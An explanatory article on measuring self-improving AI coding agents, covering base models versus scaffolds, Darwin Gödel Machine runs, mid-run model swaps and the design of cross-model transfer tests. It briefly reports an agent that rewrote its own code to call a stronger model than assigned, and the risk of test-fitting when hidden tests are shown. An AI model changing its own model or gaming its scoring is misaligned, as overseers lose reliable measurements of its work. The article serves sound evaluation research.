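# Base model swaps and cross-model transfer tests in claims that AI agents improved themselves

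## The language model, the scaffold, and what an agent changes when it improves itself

A self-improving AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks and edits its own code, prompts or tools to do later tasks better. Researchers measure the effect on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring, and when the score goes up they usually report that the agent has improved itself. But the score also depends on the language model. Developers often replace language models, sometimes in the middle of an experiment, and a stronger model can raise the score even if the agent's edits have no effect. Researchers can also swap the model on purpose to find out how much of a gain comes from the edits. In a cross-model transfer test, they run both the original and the improved agent on a model that played no part in the experiment and compare the two again.

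### What the model does and what the scaffold does

Much of this research uses coding agents because ordinary software tests can score their work. An agent's *base model* (called a "foundation model" or "backbone" in some papers) is the language model it calls. The model takes in text, returns text, and keeps nothing between calls. The *scaffold* is everything around the model that shapes its work: prompts, tools, memory, and the control code that decides what goes into the next call. Many papers from 2026 call it a "harness". In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and Σ is the scaffold.

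*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes a coding agent in which the scaffold and the language model have clearly separate jobs. When the task is to fix a bug, the scaffold sends the model the bug report, some instructions and a record of the work so far. In each step, the model only writes a short thought about what to do next and a single command, such as one that replaces lines 404 to 407 of the open file with new text. The scaffold runs the command, puts the output into the next prompt, and calls the model again.

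How a scaffold runs the model's commands can affect the agent's score. In SWE-agent, the file viewer shows at most 100 lines at a time. A search that finds more than 50 matches returns none of them, only advice to search more narrowly. A syntax checker rejects broken edits and shows the model the error, and the scaffold shortens every output older than the last five to one line. In Yang and colleagues' tests on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports, GPT-4 Turbo solved 11% with a plain Linux shell and 18% with these tools. A different search tool, which showed matches one by one as a text editor does for a human, lowered the score. The model tended to page through all the matches and solved 12.0%, compared with 15.7% when it had no special search tool.

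Other scaffolds give the model more freedom, or much less. Among the scaffolds that *SWE-MILE* (2026) lists, mini-SWE-agent provides only a Bash shell, RepairAgent restricts which tools the model can use at each stage, and Agentless replaces free exploration with a fixed sequence of locating the fault, repairing it and validating the repair. The choice of scaffold greatly affects scores. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) noted that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on SWE-bench Lite with an early scaffold and 28.3% with the best one.

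The model matters at least as much. In August 2024, GPT-4o scored 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 similar tasks, with the best open-source scaffold that OpenAI tried. In July 2025 the SWE-bench team announced 65% on the same set for mini-SWE-agent, which is about 100 lines of Python. The scaffold had become simpler, so newer models almost certainly account for most of the difference. The team now keeps a leaderboard on which every model runs in mini-SWE-agent, so that differences in score come from the models. But it warns that results from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent may not be comparable, because version 2 changed how the model issues commands.

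### One round of an improvement run

In an *improvement run*, a program repeatedly changes an agent's scaffold, scores the new version on tasks, and keeps or drops it. The run starts from a *seed agent* with its original scaffold and returns the best agent it found, the *evolved agent*. The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Its seed agent had one tool for shell commands and another for viewing and editing files, which could edit a file only by overwriting all of it. Zhang and colleagues kept the seed agent this simple so that any improvement would be easy to see.

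A round begins with the choice of a parent. The run stores its working agents in an archive and draws from it at random, with weights that favour high scorers that do not yet have many children. The weight is

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where α is the agent's score, as a fraction of tasks solved, and n is the number of its working children. An agent that solves 20% of its tasks and has no children gets a weight of about 0.05. One that solves 50% gets 0.5, so the run is some ten times likelier to pick it, but after four working children its weight drops to 0.1 and other agents get a turn.

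The next step is to learn from the parent's failures. The agent could in principle read its own logs, but Zhang and colleagues gave the job to a separate model, OpenAI's o1, because they found it reasoned better than the alternatives at the time. o1 received the parent's code, the log of a failed attempt, the faulty patch and the hidden tests the patch had failed. From these it wrote one proposed improvement as a GitHub issue, the kind of ticket programmers file against a project. Showing o1 the hidden tests makes cheating possible, but Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and changes by hand and reported no sign of edits that memorised particular tests.

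The parent then handles the ticket as an ordinary programming job, except that it edits its own code, producing a child agent with a slightly different scaffold. The run scores the child on 10 tasks and, if it can still edit code, on 50 more. On the SWE-bench tasks, a child that solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive is tested on a further 140. A child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent. Only 51.3% of the children in the SWE-bench run qualified. Two of the final agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, but later descendants outscored every earlier agent. The whole run took 80 rounds and about two weeks, and cost an estimated $22,000.

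The system in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) checks only that each new version of the agent is structurally sound and runs, without scoring it. The paper reports a rise from 60.0% to 85.6% on SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark, compared with 86.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine in the same set-up. Even so, a particular model still writes the edits, and the final benchmark test still runs on a particular model.

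### What changes and what stays frozen

The base model is a *frozen model*, meaning that its weights (θ in the notation above) stay the same throughout the run while Σ changes. Some newer systems also train the weights during the run. The agent also cannot modify the parts of the system that control the run, which in the Darwin Gödel Machine include the archive and the rule for choosing parents. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) separates a frozen model M, an editable harness H containing the agent's source code and its notes on earlier changes, and a fixed interface K that calls the model, executes commands and records the run.

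An agent can use more than one frozen model. The *modifying model* is the base model in use while the agent edits its scaffold, and the *solving model* is the base model in use while it works on benchmark tasks for its score. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) filled both roles. In its run on Polyglot, a second coding benchmark, Claude still made the edits but OpenAI's o3-mini solved the tasks, partly because it was faster to run. Claude's edits were therefore kept or discarded based on how well they worked with o3-mini, and a third model, o1, suggested what to edit.

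A single end-to-end score does not show what produced a gain. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a score combines the solving model's initial ability, the quality of the modifying model's edits, and how well the solving model uses those edits. When one model fills both roles, the last two cannot be separated.

### The benchmarks

Four benchmarks come up again and again in these experiments.

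*SWE-bench Verified* has 500 tasks from GitHub issues in open-source Python projects. The agent gets the code and the text of the issue, and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. Some of these tests failed before the original programmer's fix, and the others already passed. OpenAI and the benchmark's makers had 93 developers weed out tasks with vague descriptions or unfair tests, but OpenAI warned that models had probably been trained on some of this public code. Scores from different testers may not cover exactly the same tasks. For example, Epoch AI's evaluations use only the 484 tasks it has validated on its infrastructure, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

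*SWE-bench Lite* is an earlier subset of the same original 2,294 tasks, with 300 tasks, and is cheaper to run. The SWE-bench team limited it to self-contained fixes, which touch a single file in at most three places.

The makers of the coding assistant Aider introduced *Polyglot* as a harder coding test (Aider, 2024). According to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* page, it uses 225 of the hardest exercises from the teaching site Exercism, in six programming languages, and allows two attempts at each, with the test results shown after the first. Zhang and colleagues allow only one attempt, so their Polyglot scores are not directly comparable with those on the public leaderboard.

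*Terminal-Bench* tests agents on command-line jobs such as compiling software or training a model. Each task contains an instruction, an isolated software environment, a test suite and a reference solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). Versions 2.0 and 2.1 each have 89 tasks, so a single task is worth a little over one percentage point. *SelfSearch* (2026) compares its evolved agent with nine other harnesses on version 2.1. Some experimenters split the tasks. For example, *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) uses 36 for development and holds back 53 for the final test.

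### Which part earned the gain?

The Darwin Gödel Machine's headline result is a rise from 20.0% to 50.0% on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. If the model's weights and the tasks stayed the same, the new scaffold accounts for all 30 points, in the sense that putting the old one back would lose them. But a scaffold's score depends on the model using it. The 30-point gain is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), and it doesn't show what the same edits would do for any other model.

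The run may have found a *general scaffold improvement*, meaning edits that should help most models because they fix a problem most models would have. Several of the Darwin Gödel Machine's edits look like this. The evolved agent can view part of a file and replace a single string, whereas the seed agent had to rewrite the whole file. It also makes several attempts at a task and has a model choose the best. It is hard to see why these changes would help only Claude.

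The gain may instead be a *fit to one frozen model*, meaning that the edits compensate for tendencies of the model used in the run. It would then shrink, disappear or become a loss on a model with different tendencies. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), which presents a later system of the same family, describes this possibility as tuning the scaffold to "the quirks of a single foundation model". Zhang and colleagues themselves note that a testing tool made for one set-up may confuse an agent in another.

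The way a run selects its agents gives some reason to expect them to fit the model they were scored with. Every child in the SWE-bench run was scored with the same solving model, so an edit that helps only that model counts as much as one that would help all models. The prompt used to get improvements from o1 included an instruction to avoid anything specific to one repository or GitHub issue, but no instruction to make changes that would work with other models. For the Polyglot run, the prompt also included rules for describing a tool to the model, such as a ban on the arguments `minItems` and `maxItems`. These rules probably reflect what one provider's interface accepted at the time, and have little to do with programming.

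The low starting point makes the gain more likely to transfer to other models, since almost any model will do better with a decent file editor. But it also makes the gain weaker evidence of what self-improvement can add. *TransHarness* (2026) cites a comparison in which an evolved version of a simple Python harness still trailed OpenCode, a mature coding agent, when both used the same model on tasks neither had seen. Going from 20% to 50% may largely mean catching up with scaffolds that human engineers had already built. *TransHarness* also warns that some systems search for better scaffolds and evaluate them on the same tasks, which can fit the scaffold to the benchmark. Testing on new tasks can expose that problem, but detecting a fit to the model requires changing the model.

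Running the evolved agent on a second model is not enough to show whether its improvements carry over to that model. Yang and colleagues designed SWE-agent around GPT-4 Turbo, with which it solved 12.5% of the full SWE-bench. With Claude 3 Opus it solved 10.5%. They took this as evidence that the design was portable, and it may have been. But they reported no score for Claude with the plain shell, so those figures don't show whether the tools helped Claude as much as they helped GPT-4 Turbo, less, or not at all.

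## How the language model can change during an improvement run

An improvement run can last long enough for the language model to change partway through. The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes an eight-day run. Researchers may replace the model, the company that hosts it may alter it, or the agent may switch to another one. Some runs use several models from the start, and others change models only for the final test. Most of these changes can raise the score even if the scaffold is no better.

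### One model edits and another solves

Some runs use one model to modify the agent and another to solve the tasks, but keep both fixed throughout, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot run. The score curve then has no jump caused by a model swap. Every agent uses the same model to solve the tasks, so differences in score come from the scaffold or chance. *AlgoEvolve* (2026), which evolves trading programs, deliberately uses this arrangement. Google's Gemini Pro rewrites the instructions, while the smaller Gemini Flash writes the programs at every stage, so a late gain can't come from a stronger model writing the programs.

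When a strong model edits a weak model's scaffold, the run shows how the strong model's edits can help the weak one, and it would be misleading to say that the weak model improved itself. A configuration file that names the model in each role is enough to prevent this confusion. For the digital-avatar agent in *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026), developers keep the model fixed during each stage of scaffold changes and save a numbered snapshot of the configuration.

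### The team upgrades the model midway

If a team switches to a better model in the middle of a run, the archive will contain scores from two models. In an invented example, a run scores the seed agent A and two other agents, B and C, before the switch. After the switch, the run picks B as a parent again and produces D, but the edit does nothing, so D is exactly as good as B. If the new model adds 15 points to every agent's score, D's recorded score will be 15 points higher than B's.

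| Agent | Parent | Old model | New model | Score in the archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (seed) | none | 20% | 35% | 20% |
| B | A | 30% | 45% | 30% |
| C | B | 40% | 55% | 40% |
| D | B | 30% | 45% | 45% |

When D enters the archive, the best score so far rises from 40% to 45%, although C has the better scaffold. Parent selection also favors D. Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula, with no children yet for either agent, D gets a weight of 0.38 and C gets 0.27. If the run had scored C on the new model, C's weight would be 0.62. D also passes the 40% threshold for the longer test, which it would have missed on the old model. If the run stopped here, it would return D instead of C and report a gain of 25 points, but D's scaffold gain is 10 points on either model, while C's is 20.

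A real upgrade of the language model wouldn't help every agent equally. It would also leave behind logs of the old model's failures, so the model that suggests improvements may keep proposing fixes for mistakes that the new model no longer makes.

If an archive stores the solving model's name and version next to each score, readers can see when the model changed. Without that record, the best clue is a sudden change in how often new agents improve on the best agent so far. In the eight-day run above, only 7 of the 99 rewrites did so. If most rewrites suddenly started to succeed, a change of model would be a more likely explanation than a series of unusually good edits.

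There seems to be no documented case of a team upgrading the model midway through a published improvement run, though the way these runs work makes it a risk. Such a case could be hard to spot because papers don't always state which model produced each score.

### The provider changes the model behind the same name

Researchers usually request a commercial model by a name such as `gpt-4o`, which the provider can point to a newer version at any time. Providers typically also offer *pinned* names, such as `gpt-4o-2024-05-13`, which should always lead to the same version.

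Model versions that share a name can behave quite differently. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that its accuracy in distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 improved at the same task. *ChatLog* (2023) found that ChatGPT's score on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, dropped from 58.07% in March to 48.20% in April. An improvement run that didn't pin the model version and spanned one of these changes would have shown a sudden rise or drop in its scores.

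The two GPT-4 versions were separate releases, so pinning would have avoided that drop. But pinning doesn't rule out every change, because providers also update weights, safety policies and serving software without changing the address that receives requests, according to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026).

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) measured how often hosted models change. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and some providers return the highest of these probabilities on request. Every hour, Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints (models as served by a particular provider) and asked for one token back. The probabilities fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared the averages of neighbouring 24-request windows. They flagged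 a change only if the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its usual level for that endpoint.

Over more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, an average of 0.86 changes a year for each endpoint they tracked. The rate was 2.2 a year at Fireworks and zero at OpenAI, where they tracked 19 endpoints. If changes come at a steady rate, the chance of a change during a two-week run on one endpoint is about 3% at the average rate and about 8% at the Fireworks rate. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, which anyone can download but companies may serve in different ways. When the researchers asked about some of the changes, Lambda and Nebius would not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

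The method behind these figures can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. It works only on endpoints that return probabilities, which were 23% of those that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. The ten providers did not include Anthropic, whose Claude models the Darwin Gödel Machine used for most of its work. Chauvin and colleagues also didn't measure how the changes affected benchmark scores, so some changes may have made little difference to an agent.

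This kind of swap does not show up in a log of model names, because the name stays the same. To detect it, a team would have to send the same few prompts at regular intervals and compare the answers. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that their hourly check, which uses token probabilities, costs $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices. For providers that don't return probabilities, *You've Changed* (2025) describes a statistical test that compares stored text from different dates, using features such as word count and the share of long words. In an improvement run, this text should also come from fixed prompts, because each new scaffold changes what the model writes.

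### The agent switches to a stronger model

An agent that can rewrite its own code may be able to rewrite the line that names its model. *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that edits its own code while the code is running, including the part that does the editing. GPT-4o modified the code and GPT-3.5 solved the problems. Each model call in the problem-solving code that the agent wrote contains the setting `model='gpt-3.5-turbo'`, so switching models could be as simple as changing one string.

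Yin and colleagues tested two variants. One could solve tasks only with GPT-3.5 and "closed-book", which presumably means without outside information, while the other had no constraints. Both started from a prompt that asks the model to reason step by step. The table includes that prompt's score with GPT-3.5, which Yin and colleagues took from an earlier paper.

| Benchmark | Starting prompt | Constrained agent | Unconstrained agent |
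|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension, F1 score) | 64.2 | 80.9 | 90.5 |
| MGSM (maths problems in several languages) | 28.0% | 64.2% | 90.6% |
| MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 65.4% | 70.9% | 87.9% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.2% | 34.9% | 55.7% |

Yin and colleagues attribute the unconstrained agent's lead mainly to its "spontaneous requests for assistance from more powerful models such as GPT-4o" in some tasks. On MMLU and GPQA, lifting the constraints raised the score more than three times as much as all of the constrained agent's edits did. The paper doesn't say how many calls the agent made to GPT-4o or in which tasks. An appendix reports the starting prompt's results on GPT-4o, but only for MGSM, where accuracy stayed around 30% over 30 trials, barely above the GPT-3.5 score. Taken at face value, this means that GPT-4o alone did not produce the 90.6% and that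 the agent's new scaffold also mattered. The paper reports no such comparison for the other three benchmarks, so the scaffold's contribution to those scores is unknown.

It is debatable whether the switch to GPT-4o counts as self-improvement. The agent found the change on its own, and the change was useful. But a human could have made it by editing a single setting, and GPT-4o's greater ability came from OpenAI's training. The switch would also spoil a cross-model transfer test. An agent with GPT-4o written into its code would keep calling GPT-4o after researchers moved it to another base model, so its gain would seem to transfer very well.

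The same paper includes a case with a similar score curve but the opposite cause. In the Game of 24, a player must combine four numbers to make 24. After six failed attempts to improve its model-based method, the agent replaced it with an ordinary search algorithm and solved every puzzle. That gain should remain after any change of model, because the model no longer solves the puzzles.

In both cases the score jumps after a single edit, but the log of model calls contains calls to GPT-4o in one case and hardly any calls in the other. Developers can prevent the model switch by putting the choice of model in code that the agent can't edit, such as the fixed interface K from the previous section.

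### The search draws on several models

Some systems use a pool of models from the start. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that evolves computer programs for tasks such as multiplying matrices in fewer steps. Gemini 2.0 Flash makes many quick suggestions, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro makes occasional better ones. The evolved program is usually ordinary code that runs without a language model, so the pool affects only the edits. A stronger pool can't raise an existing program's score, but it can make scores improve faster during the run. When Novikov and colleagues used only one small model on the matrix problem, the results were clearly worse.

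*CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes an open-source system of the same kind, shows the effect of model choice more clearly. It repeated one search with several other models, three times each. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o4-mini all beat AlphaEvolve's reported best result on a circle-packing problem within the normal budget. The smaller gpt-oss-20B also beat it, but only after 50 more rounds, so on this problem, at least, using a weaker model mostly delayed the result.

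In Lange, Imajuku and Cetin's *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), a bandit algorithm picks the model for each edit. It tries all the models, favours those whose edits have brought the largest improvements, and still uses the others occasionally. *MadEvolve* (2026) adopted the method because small models are often good enough early in a search, while more capable ones are better at refining code that is already good. The mix of models shifts throughout such a run, so its performance curve has no single step that can be traced to a swap. A late gain may come from the good code that has built up, from more frequent use of a stronger model, or from both.

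Lange and colleagues compared three ways of choosing models on a circle-packing problem: GPT-5-nano alone, a pool in which every model was equally likely to be chosen, and the bandit. The bandit did best, but the size of its lead is unclear, because they describe it as "slightly" ahead of the equal pool in the figure caption and "significantly" ahead in the text. The comparison also doesn't show that using several models helps in itself, because the only single model tested was GPT-5-nano, which is weak.

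The call records in *Formally Verified Code Synthesis for Structured Data Translation* (2026) support that doubt. The project ran ShinkaEvolve with four OpenAI models and counted how often the system chose each model and how many successful programs it wrote.

| Model | Share of selections | Share of successful programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33.7% | 53.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 26.3% | 28.2% |
| o4-mini | 25.3% | 14.1% |
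| GPT-5-nano | 14.7% | 4.2% |

When selected, GPT-5 succeeded more than five times as often as GPT-5-nano. Some of a pool's advantage over GPT-5-nano alone probably comes from having a stronger model in it. A team that logs selections and successes by round could check whether its late gains coincide with the strongest model being selected more often.

Score changes are harder to interpret when an agent can call several models to solve tasks. In one of their experiments, Lange and colleagues evolved a scaffold for competition maths problems and ran every version on gpt-4.1-nano, so the scores remained comparable. By contrast, the agents in *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (2026) can call several models. One of them, which Claude Opus 4.8 evolved, scored 0.751 with calls to GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-Mini. The scaffold decides which model gets which question, so a run could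 raise its score just by sending more questions to the stronger model. That paper helpfully lists the models beside each score, but the share of calls that went to each model would be more useful.

### The model changes only for the final score

A team may search with a cheap model and use a stronger one for the final test, as happened with the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The scores from the search can still be compared with each other, and the final score is valid on its own. But subtracting the seed agent's earlier score from the final score is a mistake, because the difference includes the effect of changing models.

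Suppose instead that the run in the invented example stays on the old model and returns agent C, which the team then tests on the new model. C scores 55%, which is 35 points above the seed agent's 20% on the old model, but 15 of those points come from the model change. To isolate the scaffold gain, the team has to run the seed agent on the new model too, where it scores 35%. Without that score, readers can't work out the scaffold gain from the published numbers.

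### Pinned versions, call logs and the bridge run

Pinning the model to a dated version is the easiest precaution. Yin and colleagues give dated versions for both of their models, `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` and `gpt-3.5-turbo-0125`, so anyone repeating the experiment knows which ones to request. Pinning doesn't protect a run if the provider changes how it serves the model or retires the version.

A call log covers most of the other cases. For every call, it should record the time, the model name requested, the model name the provider returned (if any), the agent that made the call, and whether the call was for editing or solving. The logging code has to be somewhere the agent can't edit it, because an agent that rewrites its own calls could remove the logging by accident.

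If a swap has already happened, or has to happen, a *bridge run* can reconnect the scores on either side of it. It works like this:

1. Pause the run at the end of a round and save the archive, with the old scores and the name of the old model.
2. Choose the agents to score again. The seed agent and the current best are essential. If the whole archive is too expensive, add a sample of weak and strong agents, including those most likely to become parents.
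3. Run these agents, with their code unchanged, on the new model. Use the same tasks and the same limits on time and calls as before, and repeat each test several times.
4. If the old model is still available, run the same agents on it again as well. This shows whether the old scores still hold.
5. Compare the scaffold gains on the two models. If they are about equal, the improvement has survived the swap. The difference between them is the *interaction*, the part of the gain that depends on the model.
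6. Put the new scores into the archive, recalculate the best score so far and the parents' weights, and resume. An agent with only an old score should not compete with agents that have new ones.

In the invented example, the bridge run would raise the scores of A, B and C to 35%, 45% and 55%. D would be no better than its parent, and C would again be the best agent. The team could then report a gain of 20 points on the new model.

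The repeats in step 3 matter because an unchanged agent's score can vary a lot. In *Trace Evolution Bench* (2026), one agent scored 20.0% in one round and 42.5% in the next without any change to its code. For an agent that solves 40% of 60 tasks, chance can give repeat scores a standard deviation of up to six points. Averaging four runs halves that standard deviation.

Pairing the results also helps. *HookEvo* (2026) compares each new version with its parent on the same task, trial and random seed, using the same frozen model, and counts how many failures became successes and how many successes became failures. In a bridge run, the same count would show whether equal totals come from very different sets of solved tasks.

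*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) contains the closest published procedure to a bridge run, though its experiment changed the tasks and kept the same editing model. A new software dependency, with new tests, appeared after round 8. At round 20 the experimenters updated the stored programs' scores and feedback, rebuilt the records that the selection rule uses, and continued the run. The paper also notes that the AlphaEvolve report doesn't specify whether stored programs get new scores when conditions change.

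Re-scoring every agent is the safest choice when the archive is small. *Sports Agent* (2026), which answers questions about sports data, evaluated 30 successive versions of its scaffold on one fixed test set. The score rose from 78.2 to 89.0, with a peak of 89.5 at version 19. For larger archives, *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), a continuously updated benchmark of agents in games, gives an idea of the cost. When 16 new models joined, the benchmark kept 28,573 old game episodes for 15 unchanged entries and ran only 2,081 new ones to check them, at a cost of $11,700. But it re-ran the eight entries whose scaffold had changed, which took 34,725 episodes. An archive after a model swap is more like those eight entries, since every agent in it now runs on a different model. Re-scoring a small sample of agents can show that scores have moved, but it doesn't give new scores for the rest.

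## How a cross-model transfer test is designed and read

A cross-model transfer test deliberately compares the seed and evolved agents on a second model, usually after the improvement run has ended. A bridge run makes the same comparison because someone has already replaced the first model.

### The four cells

The test needs four scores. Call the run's model m and the new model m′, the seed agent's scaffold h0 and the evolved agent's scaffold h1. S(m, h0) is then the seed agent's score on the run's model, and so on. In the invented run from earlier, the seed agent scored 20% and the best evolved agent 40%. Suppose that the new model is much stronger:

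| | Seed scaffold (h0) | Evolved scaffold (h1) | Scaffold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run's model (m) | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| New model (m′) | 70% | 85% | 15 points |
| Model effect | 50 points | 45 points | |

Four quantities follow from the table:

- The scaffold gain on the run's model is G(m) = S(m, h1) − S(m, h0). On the new model it is G(m′) = S(m′, h1) − S(m′, h0).
- The model effect with a given scaffold h is M(h) = S(m′, h) − S(m, h).
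- The interaction is I = G(m′) − G(m), here −5 points. It also equals M(h1) − M(h0).
- The total is T = S(m′, h1) − S(m, h0), here 65 points.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, call a grid of two models and two scaffolds the "minimal valid design" for separating a model's contribution from a scaffold's. Task order, execution environment, scoring script, model settings and stopping rules must be the same in all four cells. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, also fix the software that serves the model, the context window (how much text the model can take in at once), the time limit and the random seeds. They let each scaffold keep its own prompts, tool formats and retry rules because these are part of the scaffolds being compared.

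The total is easy to state and hard to divide. Someone who changes the scaffold first and the model second gets

T = G(m) + M(h1) = 20 + 45,

while someone who changes the model first gets

T = M(h0) + G(m′) = 50 + 15.

Both sums are correct, but the scaffold gets 20 points in one and 15 in the other. The 5-point difference is the interaction, so the order matters unless the interaction is zero. Averaging the two orders gives the scaffold (20 + 15)/2 = 17.5 points and the model 47.5, which splits the interaction equally between them.

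Wang and colleagues use the same idea for a grid of five models and five scaffolds. They write each score as the sum of an overall mean, a model effect, a scaffold effect, an interaction and run-to-run noise, and they average each effect over everything else. In a two-by-two grid, the gap between their two scaffold effects is the 17.5 points above. Their interaction term is the distance between a cell and the sum of the mean, model effect and scaffold effect, which is a quarter of I in the same grid. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also reports residuals of this kind, so interactions from different papers are directly comparable only if the papers define them the same way.

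Averaging the gains on the two models splits the total fairly, but it hides whether the gain transfers from one model to the other. Gains of 20 and 15 points average 17.5, and so do gains of 35 and 0.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested three models with three scaffolds of their own design, running each combination twice on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Between the barest scaffold and the fullest, GLM-5.1's success rate rose from 52.5% to 65.5% and GPT-5.4's from 55.0% to 63.5%. GLM-5.1 gained 4.5 points more than GPT-5.4, an interaction large enough to reverse their ranking. The team counts six such reversals in nine comparisons, but three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, which is one success in 200 attempts.

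### When a cell is missing

A transfer test is most likely to mislead when it omits the seed agent's score on the new model. In the invented example, the evolved agent scores 85% on the new model. That could be a gain of 15 points, no gain or a loss of 5 points, depending on whether the seed agent would have scored 70%, 85% or 90%.

A paper can look complete without the missing cell because the first split of the total, G(m) + M(h1), doesn't use it. The paper can report 20 points from the scaffold and 45 from the new model, which add up to 65, but this sum doesn't show whether the scaffold helps the new model.

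There is also no rule of thumb for filling the gap, because studies disagree about whether the model or the scaffold affects scores more. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) fitted a statistical model to scores from many benchmarks and found that the choice of model moved scores over a range of 0.451, compared with 0.087 for the choice of scaffold. In Zhang, Xu and colleagues' grid, the variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues had picked models that were close together on a coding leaderboard, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

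Other missing scores matter less. If nobody tested the seed agent on the run's model under the final conditions, G(m′) is still a valid scaffold gain, and it may be all that a user of the new model wants to know. But it doesn't show how much of the original gain transferred. A score from the search can't replace a missing score, because it usually covers different tasks or fewer repeats.

Some recent papers correctly compare the evolved scaffold with the initial one on the same model. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) runs both the seed and the evolved scaffold in each of five alternative model settings. *SEAGym* (2026) measures every transferred gain against the initial scaffold run with the same model on the same tasks.

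### Points, failures removed and log-odds

Whether the old or the new model gained more in the invented example depends on the scale. Besides percentage points, the gain can be measured as the share of remaining failures that the new scaffold removes, (S1 − S0)/(1 − S0), where S0 and S1 are the scores with the old and new scaffolds. It can also be measured as the change in log-odds, ln[S1/(1 − S1)] − ln[S0/(1 − S0)], where the odds are the ratio of successes to failures.

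| Scale | Run's model, 20% to 40% | New model, 70% to 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20 | 15 |
| Share of failures removed | 25% | 50% |
| Change in log-odds | 0.98 | 0.89 |

In points, the run's model gained more. By failures removed, the new model gained twice as much, and in log-odds they are nearly level.

In real scores too, which model gained more can depend on whether gains are measured in points or as a share of failures removed. Lin and colleagues measured how much various models gained on SWE-bench Verified from scaffolds that had evolved with them. Qwen3-32B went from 3.6% to 8.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 from 74.2% to 76.8%. Qwen3-32B gained more points, 4.4 against 2.6, but its failures fell by less than 5%, while Opus's fell by about 10%. The scaffolds evolved in separate runs, so these aren't transfer results, but transfer gains can be compared in the same two ways.

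Percentage points translate directly into extra tasks solved, but they put strong models at a disadvantage, since a model that starts at 70% can gain at most 30 points. The share of failures removed corrects for this, but it assumes every failure is fixable, and some benchmark tasks may have tests that no agent can pass. Log-odds have no ceiling, but they can make a tiny gain look large. A rise from 1% to 2% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 67%, which is why Qwen3-32B's gain is six times as large as Opus's on this scale.

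Researchers can avoid most of the problem by choosing the scale in advance and publishing all four scores. If the evolved scaffold helps one model and hurts the other, the choice of scale hardly matters, because each model's change in score has the same sign on all three scales.

### What a positive result can mean

If the evolved agent beats the seed agent on the new model, the run may have produced a general improvement. The same result could also have several less impressive explanations, and each needs its own control.

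A gain that only makes up for a weak seed agent will transfer easily. To check for this, researchers can run a competent human-made scaffold on both models and see whether the evolved one beats it. *SelfSearch* makes a similar comparison with an agent found using DeepSeek V4 Pro. Running on DeepSeek V4 Flash, the agent solved 73 of 89 Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks, tying with Codex, the best of nine public scaffolds on that model. The search cost $4.03. *SkillOpt* (2026), which evolves written instructions for agents, compares its evolved instructions with ones written by human experts.

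If a transfer test reuses the run's tasks, advice that suits only those tasks can help the new model as much as the old one. Testing on unseen tasks, preferably of a different kind, controls for this. *Harmony Harness* (2026) moved scaffolds between two secure-coding benchmarks, BaxBench and SecRepoBench. Scaffolds from an earlier system, Meta-Harness, scored 3.6 and 10.0 points below the baseline in the two directions. Harmony Harness stores general changes separately from benchmark-specific ones and transfers only the general ones. Its scaffolds gained 14.2 and 23.3 points.

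Ideally, a transfer test should use a new model and new tasks together. *Agentic Harness Engineering* evolved its scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2, reused that benchmark for its cross-model test, and covered new tasks in a separate experiment. *SEAGym* varies both together. There, a scaffold evolved with GPT-5.4 raised GPT-5.4's score by 5.5 points on familiar kinds of tasks but lowered it by 7.5 points on unfamiliar ones, so it failed to generalise to them even without a change of model.

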